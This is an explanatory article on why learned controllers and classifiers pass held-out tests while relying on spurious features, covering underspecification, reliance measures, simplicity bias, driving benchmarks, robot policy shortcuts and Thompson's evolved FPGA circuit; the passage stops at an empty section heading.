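# Why learned controllers pass their tests without being robust, and how to find the features they rely on

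## What a learned controller is, and what it means to rely on a feature

A controller, or policy, is a rule that turns what a system senses into its next action. Household thermostats and aircraft autopilots both contain one. For most of the history of engineering, a person wrote the rule and could explain every term in it. In a learned controller, the rule is in a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure tunes those numbers until the network does well on examples or at a task. Learned controllers steer cars, make robots walk and play video games.

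Builders keep learned controllers because they passed tests. This is a weaker reason for trust than it sounds, because a network can pass by using a cue that merely accompanied the right one. A driving network might brake for pedestrians, or it might brake for the painted crossings where the pedestrians in its training data happened to stand. Both rules produce the same behavior on streets like those in the training data, but a network that brakes only for crossings won't brake when somebody steps out between parked cars away from one.

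A controller is a function π that takes an observation x and returns an action π(x). *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one for a simulated humanoid robot. Fifty times a second, it takes in a depth reading and 82 numbers (the direction of gravity, joint angles and speeds, the commanded velocity, its own last action and so on) and returns 15 numbers that set targets for the leg and waist joints. It also carries 3,609 numbers of memory from each step to the next. For a controller with memory, x includes both the current inputs and the memory.

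### Three ways to obtain one

The first way is imitation, in which engineers record an expert doing the task and adjust the network until its output matches what the expert did. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the network to predict the recorded actions. The second way is reward, in which the designer writes a scoring rule, the network acts, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The third is evolution, which needs neither an expert nor a way to trace the score back to single actions. It scores a population of networks on the task, drops the poor ones, copies the good ones with random changes, and repeats. *Robot Control*, a summary of work from 1994 to 1997 by the Neural Networks Research Group, describes controllers evolved for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target past obstacles and for a simulated miniature robot running in a maze.

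All three procedures keep whatever scored well, regardless of why. For instance, a controller trained to imitate an expert can rely on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it, a failure known as causal confusion.

### What a test from the same source measures

Before trusting a network, its builders normally set aside a random part of the data, train the network on the rest, and test it on the part they set aside. This held-out test catches memorisation and estimates how well the network will do on new cases from the same source. It gives no information about how well the network will do on cases from any other source.

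Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this limit with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judge by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between location and category. It had learned the location rule. Testing it on more held-out pictures with the same layout would not have revealed this, because several rules scored equally well in both training and testing, a situation called underspecification.

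A feature is a property of the input, such as the position of a ball, that could influence the output. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in training and testing but not elsewhere, as location did in the example. A shortcut is a decision rule built on a spurious feature. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in which a controller is trained and tested and those in which it is later used. A feature is therefore spurious only relative to some shift. The location rule would do no harm if every star anyone ever photographed were at the top right or bottom left.

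### Recordings and real driving

Unlike a picture classifier's outputs, a controller's outputs change its later inputs. An open-loop test does not capture this effect, because it scores the controller's proposed actions against a recording without letting the controller act. In a closed-loop test, the controller acts, and its actions affect what it senses next.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Open-loop scoring tests the controller only in situations the expert reached, often penalises sensible alternatives to what the expert did, and typically leaves out how other road users would respond. Closed-loop results depend on simulator physics, the details of low-level control and chance events that a recording may not contain. The first reason matters most here. A controller that drives itself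 produces its own distribution shift, because it drifts slightly and then has to act from positions the human driver was never in.

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested four driving networks that score close to human drivers on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that judges four-second plans made from recorded scenes. On the benchmark's turns, the networks' plans succeeded in 86–95% of cases under a strict rule. When the same networks controlled a car in photorealistic simulators, they passed only 9–68% of turns, depending on the network and the simulator, even though the rule was more relaxed. Most failures involved no other vehicle. Small heading errors inside the junction were enough to cause failure. In three controllers they tested, turning the car by 4° at the entry caused failure in between a fifth and a third of the turns that the controller otherwise completed, while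 moving it 5 cm sideways caused failure in 1 run in 176.

Open-loop scores still carry some information, and how much depends on the score. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla et al., 2018) found that prediction error on recordings was only weakly related to driving quality. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), the correlation with driving success over 45 networks was 0.39 for mean squared error and above 0.6 for some better-chosen measures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared published results. Among seven methods, the one whose planned path lay closest to the human's had the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM's score, which checks plans for collisions, road edges and progress, predicted closed-loop driving far better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods, where 1 would mean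 an identical ranking. Eight is a small sample, and a rank correlation only compares the methods with each other, so all eight could still be bad at turns.

### "Good enough so far" and robust

A controller that has passed every test yet applied is good enough so far. That is a statement about the past. Robustness is a stronger property: acceptable behaviour over a stated range of conditions. If J(π, c) is the controller's score under condition c, and τ is the lowest acceptable score, then robustness over a range C means

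$$J(\pi, c) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } c \in C,$$

whereas "good enough so far" means only that the inequality held for the particular conditions c₁, …, cₙ that somebody tried. Calling a controller robust without naming C and τ says very little.

Small physical differences at the start of a turn can decide whether a controller passes or fails. In one of their simulators, Gao and colleagues tested the networks on every turn from eight starts, which differed by half a metre sideways, 3° of heading, 1 m/s of speed or some extra distance. Most of the networks had mixed results on between 23% and 41% of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others; one network had mixed results on 69%. A tester who had tried only one start per turn would often have drawn the wrong conclusion.

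The choice of τ also matters. The humanoid controller that Guan and colleagues examined succeeded in 61 of the 63 combinations of seven terrains, three speeds and three initial headings. Success meant staying up for 12 seconds and covering at least 70% of the commanded distance. One run counted as a success even though it ended 3.17 m to the side of where it began, outside the corridor of obstacles it was supposed to cross, because the criterion did not include sideways drift.

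Robustness is different from using the right features, though the two often occur together. A controller that relies on a spurious feature is robust over any range in which that feature still predicts the right action. A controller can also use all the right features and still steer badly.

### Reliance

To find out which features a controller uses, one has to change them. Setting one variable by hand and observing the effect is an intervention, as opposed to watching what the variable goes along with. Reliance is how much the action changes when one feature changes and everything else stays fixed. For feature j, over N recorded inputs,

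$$R_j(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(\pi(x_i),\ \pi(x_i^{\,j \to v})\big).$$

Here $x_i^{\,j \to v}$ is the input $x_i$ with feature j set to another value v, and d is the distance between two actions, measured for example in degrees of steering.

Suppose a thermostat has two inputs, a thermometer that reports whether the house is cold and a clock that reports whether it is night. It should heat when the house is cold. In the season that supplied the training and test data, the house was cold every night and warm every day. Thermostat A heats when the house is cold, and thermostat B heats when it is night. Each is a tiny network in which one internal unit copies the thermometer and another copies the clock, and they differ only in which unit drives the boiler. We write 1 for heating and 0 for not heating.

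| | Thermostat A | Thermostat B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on held-out days from the same season | 100% | 100% |
| Does the hour accompany the right action? | Always | Always |
| Can the hour be read off the network? | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance on the hour | 0 | 1 |
| Reliance on the temperature | 1 | 0 |

The hour's correlation with the right action depends on the season's weather, not on either thermostat. We can read the hour off the network if its internal units contain that information. Only the reliance rows distinguish A from B, and they let us predict that at noon on a freezing day, A will heat the house and B will not.

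People confuse these questions in two ways. One is to mistake a feature that accompanies the output for one that influences it. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) analysed a function that, like thermostat A, returns its first input and ignores its second, on data where the two inputs are always equal. They applied Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. When the calculation fills in missing inputs with values that usually occur alongside the known ones, the ignored input receives half the credit. When it treats the known inputs as set by hand, the ignored input receives none. Janzing and colleagues argue for the second version because a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world.

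The other confusion is to assume that a network uses any property that can be read from its internal activity. Researchers often draw this conclusion when a probe, a small model trained to read a property from that activity, succeeds. In thermostat A, a probe would easily find the hour even if someone cut the wire to the clock, because "cold" and "night" coincide in that season's data. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the internal activity of BERT, a language model. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's task depended on it. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image networks that count objects, a probe recovered little about the count from some internal parts, although swapping those parts changed the network's answer.

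Measurements close to the formula already exist for robots. Guan and colleagues replaced one part of the humanoid controller's input at 252 recorded moments and recomputed the action. Replacing the depth reading did not change the action, while blanking the body readings and commands changed it a good deal. Someone who knew the controller had a depth input and saw the robot come down stairs could easily have supposed that it was using depth to find the steps. But the study was done in simulation and has not been peer reviewed, and the depth input had been held at zero in every run. Each replacement also lasted only one step, so the result does not rule out an effect from a persistent depth signal.

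The replacement value v is hard to choose. Changing one feature alone can create an input that never occurs, and the network's response may then reflect the oddity of the input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice a catch-22, because keeping features in their usual combinations again confuses accompaniment with influence. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfection for Precision*, used a compromise on a network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot motion. They replaced part of an input with the corresponding part of another recorded sample, so that each part was realistic even where the combination was not. For the thermostats, the odd combination, cold at noon, is the case of interest.

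An older measure, model reliance, compares scores instead of actions. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines it as a model's average error when one variable is scrambled, divided by its average error when none is, so a value of 2 means that the error doubles. Calculating it requires the right answers. The action-based formula doesn't require them, but it also counts changes in action that do no harm. Both measures average over many inputs, so a feature that decides the action only in one rare situation can look unused, with an action-based figure near 0 and a model reliance near 1, the value for no reliance.

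### A caution about the tank story

The best-known illustration of a shortcut is probably not true. In the usual telling, the US Army had a neural network trained to find tanks hidden among trees. It worked perfectly on held-out photographs but failed on new ones, because all the pictures with tanks had been taken in one kind of weather and all those without tanks in another. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story, none of which traces back to an experiment. They differ in the decade, the country, the kind of photograph and what the network detected (clouds, shadows, the time of day, or a difference in how the film was developed).

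The story most likely began with a question from the audience at a talk. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that some fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. No one is known to have shown that he was right. A published tank-detection project from 1964, which the essay takes to be the probable subject of the talk, reported no such failure, and its image processing removed overall brightness. By 1992 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was retelling the story in print, calling it a "legend" in one version but not in another.

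The essay quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich on his project to recognise 54 classes of insect from photographs of specimens in alcohol. His student workers photographed one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the image regions that influenced it showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects.

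## Why many different rules earn the same test score

Thomas Dietterich's insect classifier did not rely on the insects themselves, but it might have scored just as well if it had. A network can learn the wrong one of two such rules only if both fit the training and test data and something other than the score decides between them.

### The set of rules that fit

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives a simple example of the problem. Networks learned to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid, from examples whose labels fit two rules. One rule requires the brackets to nest properly, while the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule. On a test containing only such strings, a network that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows the counting rule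 scores 0%.

In general, let R_P(f) be the expected error of rule f on data from source P, and let R* be the lowest error that any rule the network can express achieves there. For a small margin ε, the near-best rules form the set

$$\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon = \{\, f : R_P(f) \le R^* + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

A held-out test estimates R_P(f), so it can show that a trained network belongs to this set, but it gives no reason to prefer one member to another. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different rules from the set.

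Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. The two pairs fit the early data equally well, but in the standard equations the first leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

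### Changing nothing but the random seed

D'Amour and his 39 co-authors, most of them at Google, then looked for the same thing in large networks. They trained one network many times and changed almost nothing between runs, often only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then gave them three kinds of stress test. The first compared scores between subgroups of the test data, and the second used data from an altered source. The third changed one thing in an input and compared the outputs, which comes close to measuring reliance.

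In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the clean photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones.

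The seed had little effect on accuracy in some tests. The standard deviation was 0.3 points on brightened photographs and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. But copies with similar accuracy can still give different answers. Two copies gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. Low accuracy accounts for part of that increase, because the copies were right on only 26% of ObjectNet, and two wrong answers can easily differ.

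The photographs show that the copies had learned different rules, but not which features the rules used. A second case, on language, comes closer to identifying a feature. The team trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to the task of deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which the wording settles the answer and one of the candidate nouns is a profession. The researchers measured how much each model's answer shifted with the pronoun's gender, and correlated the shifts with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. On a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy had no clear relation to how much a model used the stereotype, so high accuracy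 did not depend on it.

D'Amour and colleagues point out that these figures probably understate the problem, because they mostly did not vary the many other arbitrary choices in training. However, none of their cases was a controller.

Newer work on speech recognition found a starker contrast. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech model six times from identical starting weights, so the random seed changed little besides the order of the examples. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error on the held-out recordings was the worst of the six.

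A single trained network is therefore weak evidence about the method that produced it. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows that in medical imaging, a claim that one model outperforms another needs a larger margin once differences between seeds are taken into account.

### Two cues, worked through

A model with only two weights is enough to show how training chooses. Suppose the correct output y equals the input x₁. In the training data there is also a second input, a cue that always equals k times the first, so x₂ = k·x₁. The model computes

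$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

which on the training data is (w₁ + k·w₂)·x₁. It is exactly right whenever w₁ + k·w₂ = 1. The intended rule, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, satisfies this condition. So does the pure shortcut, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1/k, and so does every point on the line between them. All of them score perfectly on held-out data from the same source.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Write r = 1 − w₁ − k·w₂ for the part of the output that is still missing. For half the mean squared error L, the gradients are

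$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = -\,r\,\mathbb{E}[x_1^2], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = -\,k\,r\,\mathbb{E}[x_1^2].$$

Each step moves w₂ exactly k times as far as w₁. If both weights start at zero, then w₂ = k·w₁ throughout training. Training stops when r reaches zero, which means w₁ + k²·w₁ = 1, and therefore

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{1+k^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{k}{1+k^2}.$$

The cue contributes w₂·x₂, which is k²/(1+k²) of the output. For k = 3, the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, and the cue contributes 90% of the output. If the cue drops to zero in a new situation, the output falls to a tenth of its correct value. A steering controller would then turn the wheel 2° when the correct angle is 20°. If the cue changed sign, the output would be −0.8 times the correct value, and the car would steer the wrong way.

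Gradient descent from zero ends at the perfectly fitting rule with the smallest sum of squared weights, a property that D'Amour and colleagues also use in a theoretical analysis of a simple network. A cue with large values can have the same effect with a smaller weight, so the size of k decides the outcome, regardless of which input is the real cause. The size of k can depend on the choice of units, since recording the cue in centimetres instead of metres makes k a hundred times larger.

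Changing the random starting weights or the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into steps, also gives a different final rule with the same perfect score. Training moves the weights only along the direction (1, k), so any part of the starting weights at right angles to it stays unchanged. An optimiser that moves both weights by equal amounts would instead end at w₁ = w₂ = 1/(1+k), and for k = 3 the cue would contribute 75% of the output.

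In larger models, the optimiser also affects the order of learning. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that in multi-layer linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones, while spectral gradient descent, a simplified relative of the newer optimiser Muon, learns all patterns at the same speed.

The example is also a small case of gradient starvation. Under the definition cited in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), a network's best response to one feature shrinks as another feature gets stronger. Here the response to x₁ is 1/(1+k²), which falls as k grows, even though x₁ stays equally informative. The same remaining error r drives the updates to both weights, so w₁ stops growing once the cue has removed that error.

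### Easy features win

Real networks are not linear, and their features rarely come with a known k. But networks do tend to learn rules that are simple for them, which is called simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined two pictures into one. Every example in one class contained a handwritten 0 and a car, and every example in the other contained a handwritten 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle made no difference. Larger networks and several standard remedies did not change this.

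In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 classifier on images with a cue in the top half and the intended feature in the bottom half, both perfectly matched to the class. They varied which half was easier, and after training they blanked out the top half. The numbers in brackets are their measure of difficulty, the average number of layers a network needs before its classification settles.

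| Cue | Intended feature | Held-out score | Score with cue blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Vehicle photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| Vehicle photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.5% |
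| Characters marked with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

With two classes, guessing scores 50%. The network did not use the cue when it was harder than the intended feature. When the cue was easier, the network usually learned nothing usable about the intended feature, and its held-out score was slightly higher. The four runs averaged in the last row varied widely (standard deviation 20 points), although their held-out scores were almost identical.

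A feature's difficulty depends on the network as well as the data. In an example from Murali and colleagues, a white patch sits at the bottom left of even digits and the bottom right of odd ones. An ordinary network can use the patch to tell even digits from odd ones, but a network whose design discards position cannot.

In these experiments both features were perfect predictors. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when the easier feature is also less reliable. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the right class, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. Each artificial example was a list of 100 numbers that encoded two features. The core feature alone gave the right class 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature alone did so at most that often. The researchers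 made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal.

They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier for the same data, and counted only the excess as bias. The best classifier also uses the shortcut to some extent, because two noisy, partly correlated features together predict better than either alone.

When the two features were equally predictive, an eight-layer network favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network favoured it even though it was less predictive. At an amplification of 64, with a shortcut that was right 85% of the time, deeper networks showed more bias. Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

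The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew the two features as a coloured circle and a coloured square. When the circle had four times the area of the square, a classifier relied more on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was the more reliable guide. In pictures of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, classifiers used the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, deleting parts of the background or removing the background's colour made them rely more on the bird.

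Hermann and colleagues also prove a result about very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a₁ and a₂ be the availabilities of the two features, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the distances of the class averages from the midpoint between the classes, which grow with predictivity. For a network of ReLU units (which pass positive signals on unchanged and output zero otherwise), the difference in sensitivity to the two features is a positive factor times

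$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2.$$

The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and separation. If one feature is right 85% of the time and another 90%, the formula predicts that the network will be more sensitive to the less accurate one once it is only about 1.24 times as available as the other. The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. In a linear network, the bias is always zero.

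This is consistent with the two-cue example, where a linear model drew 90% of its output from the cue. The cues in that example matched perfectly, so rules using either one fit the data equally well. Hermann and colleagues' features matched only partly, so one linear rule fits best, and a linear model can compensate for the scale of its inputs by adjusting its weights. Their theorem also concerns how the pattern of outputs changes when a feature is rescaled, whereas the 90% is the share of the output that the cue supplied.

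The paper calls shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. This claim goes further than the proof, which covers very wide networks with one hidden layer, assumes little variation within each class, and uses a quadratic approximation for part of the mathematics. The experiments are better evidence of shortcut bias in the networks people use.

### Is it a mistake to use the cue?

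Relying on a spurious cue is often correct by the standard the network was trained to meet. If the cue really predicts the answer in the data, using it lowers the error, and a network that ignored it could score worse. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the lesions they thought cancerous. They may have used information that the photographs did not contain, in which case the best-scoring rule had to use the ink. The fault, if there is one, is that the data don't match the intended use. The ink is a reliable cue only if a doctor examines the patient before the classifier is used.

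D'Amour and colleagues accept that such structural conflicts exist but argue that these do not explain most of their own results. If the best score required the shortcut, networks trained in the same way should all have the same defect, but the defects in their networks varied with the random seed. Giving up the shortcut lowers accuracy on the standard test when there is a structural conflict, but it need not when the problem is underspecification. In a preliminary experiment on a network that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, they removed the time of day from the inputs, and the network scored just as well on the standard test.

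Retraining with new seeds can reveal that a rule is arbitrary, but agreement between seeds does not prove a structural conflict that makes the rule necessary. In Murali and colleagues' experiment, networks trained on digits paired with clothing fell close to chance in the blanked test, with little variation between runs. Yet the same kind of network could classify the clothing with about 99% accuracy when the accompanying cue was harder. The same rule appeared every time because training strongly favored the easy feature, not because the score required it.

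Simplicity bias can also help, because it favours the intended rule when that rule is the simpler one. It is a common explanation for why networks with far more weights than training examples work at all on new data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues that supports this explanation, and experiments by Teney and colleagues in which building in a preference for simplicity improved results on image tasks.

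Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a prediction about the amount of data. They treat learning as compression. A rule f costs L(f) bits to describe, plus D(f) extra bits for every example it predicts imperfectly, so with N examples the total is

$$L(f) + N\,D(f).$$

A learner that minimises this total uses a cheap shortcut s while data are scarce and switches to a costlier, more accurate intended rule g at

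$$N^* = \frac{L(g) - L(s)}{D(s) - D(g)}.$$

If the intended rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch to it comes at 20,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a small watermark. In one set-up, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape as the data grew. In another, they relied on shape at moderate amounts of data, but more data made them less robust because they switched to the watermarks, which predicted better only for the sources represented in training. Across set-ups, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This is strong support for the theory, but it comes from one artificial task, and the researchers measured a rule's description length by how quickly a network learns it.

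### What more data can and cannot do

The formula for N* also shows when extra data are useless. If the shortcut predicts as well as the intended rule, the denominator is zero, and no number of further examples of the same kind will make the learner switch to the intended rule. The switch requires some examples in which the cue does not predict the answer.

Breaking the correlation occasionally may not be enough. Suppose that in the two-cue example with k = 3, the cue is zero in one training example out of a hundred. Only the intended rule now fits every example, but gradient descent still finds the shortcut first, then approaches the intended rule about 1,100 times more slowly. Meanwhile, the squared error on held-out data is only about 0.8% of the error of a model that always outputs zero, so a builder could easily stop training there. Giving the rare examples more weight helps, as minimax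 regret training does for some controllers.

Ginjala and colleagues measured how unequally a speech model treated groups of speakers, and how much that inequality varied between random seeds. Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of similarly clean speech made the variation 1.37 times as large. Adding 500 hours of harder recordings reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. They had too few runs to separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

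A large robot dataset can still have little variety. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied controllers trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recorded robot episodes from many laboratories. When instructed in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, three of these controllers instead went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different laboratory's part of the pool. Each part contains few scenes and camera positions and overlaps little with the others, so the scene's appearance indicates which part an episode came from and therefore its likely task.

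For two equally large parts that share no viewpoints and no tasks, Xing and colleagues derive the strength of the association between viewpoint and task, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within each part, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each part, C is 0 and the association is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the association falls to a third. Even then, the viewpoint still reveals which four tasks are possible. Only overlap between the parts removes that information, and when both parts contain the same viewpoints and tasks in the same proportions, the association vanishes.

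They also produced the shortcut on a real robot. They further trained π₀, a widely used robot controller, on recordings that always paired one instruction with one camera position and a second instruction with another. When they gave the second instruction with the camera in the first position, the robot carried out the first instruction.

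## Evolved circuits, simulated creatures and animals that used the wrong cue

The camera position that misled π₀ was visible in the images it received. But in the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit that depended on physical properties of its chip which nobody had treated as inputs. The circuit was not strictly a controller, because its output did not affect what it sensed next, but Thompson used the same evolutionary procedure that other researchers use to produce controllers.

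### A circuit with no clock

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small logic cells that a user configures by loading a string of bits. The experiment used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, where each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass signals on to them. The corner had one input, which received a 1 kHz or 10 kHz tone, and one output, which was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

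Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A clock would have made it easy to tell the tones apart, because the circuit could have counted ticks during each cycle. The tones have periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, but a cell responds within a few nanoseconds. The circuit therefore had to measure time with parts about 100,000 times too fast, which many people thought was impossible.

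The population consisted of 50 strings of 1,800 bits, which were random at the start. Thompson's program loaded each string onto the real chip and played ten half-second tones in random order, five of each kind. An integrator added up the output voltage during each tone t to give a reading i_t. With S₁ for the five 1 kHz tones and S₁₀ for the five 10 kHz tones, the score was

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|.$$

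The score is high when the average output differs between the tones. Because it uses the absolute value of the difference, either tone may produce the higher output. Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that only connected its input to its output scored zero. Without this correction, such a circuit received a small positive score because the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and the search got stuck on these circuits.

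The best string in each generation passed unchanged into the next, and the other 49 were offspring of the better strings, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. The best circuit of the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was roughly copying its input to its output. At generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

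### Cells that mattered without being connected

Thompson then tried to find out which of the 100 cells affected the output. He traced the wires backwards from the output and found no path from about half of the cells, which suggested that they could have no effect. He then tested cells directly, with or without a path, using an early method similar to ablation, the practice of disabling parts of a neural network to see what changes. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the score again. It released the cell if the score fell and left it clamped otherwise, then picked another.

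This left 32 cells that could not all be clamped (held constant) without hurting performance. Some of them had no path to the output, yet clamping one of these ruined the circuit's performance. Others, in the top left corner, each had an effect too small for the automatic test to detect. The score dropped noticeably only when the program clamped all of them, so Thompson checked these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each clamp. A test that disables one part at a time can easily miss an influence that many parts share.

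In 1996 Thompson could only guess how an unconnected cell affected the others, and suggested the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbours. Later measurements on the same circuit showed that the unconnected cells all lie on or beside the route of a few signals whose timing is critical. Changing those signals' delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells, so the cells probably matter because they fine-tune delays. This does not show how a cell physically affects its neighbour's delay.

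No one has yet explained how the circuit tells a long pulse from a short one. Each cycle of a tone starts with a high pulse, which lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz, followed by a low half of equal length. The circuit's feedback loops settle within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high and then stay inactive. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output is correct for the length of the pulse that has just ended. Power consumption and internal signals showed no activity during the pulse. Neither simulations nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. The measurements ruled out several explanations, including circulating glitches and self-heating. The remaining guess is that some unintended capacitance in the silicon slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

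### Heat, position and a second chip

During evolution the chip's case was at about 31°C, give or take five degrees, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. The frequencies at which the output switched moved up or down, so at 43°C the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5°C the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

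He also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip, where the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

Most retellings make these failures sound worse than they were. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and used electromagnetic coupling. Thompson's own paper reports that the circuit worked over a ten-degree range and offers the coupling as one possibility.

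Temperature is a different kind of problem from a spurious cue such as location, which predicted the right answer in the star and moon pictures. Temperature didn't predict the tone, but it varied little in every test, so a circuit that depended on a stable temperature scored as well as one that did not.

### Making robustness part of the score

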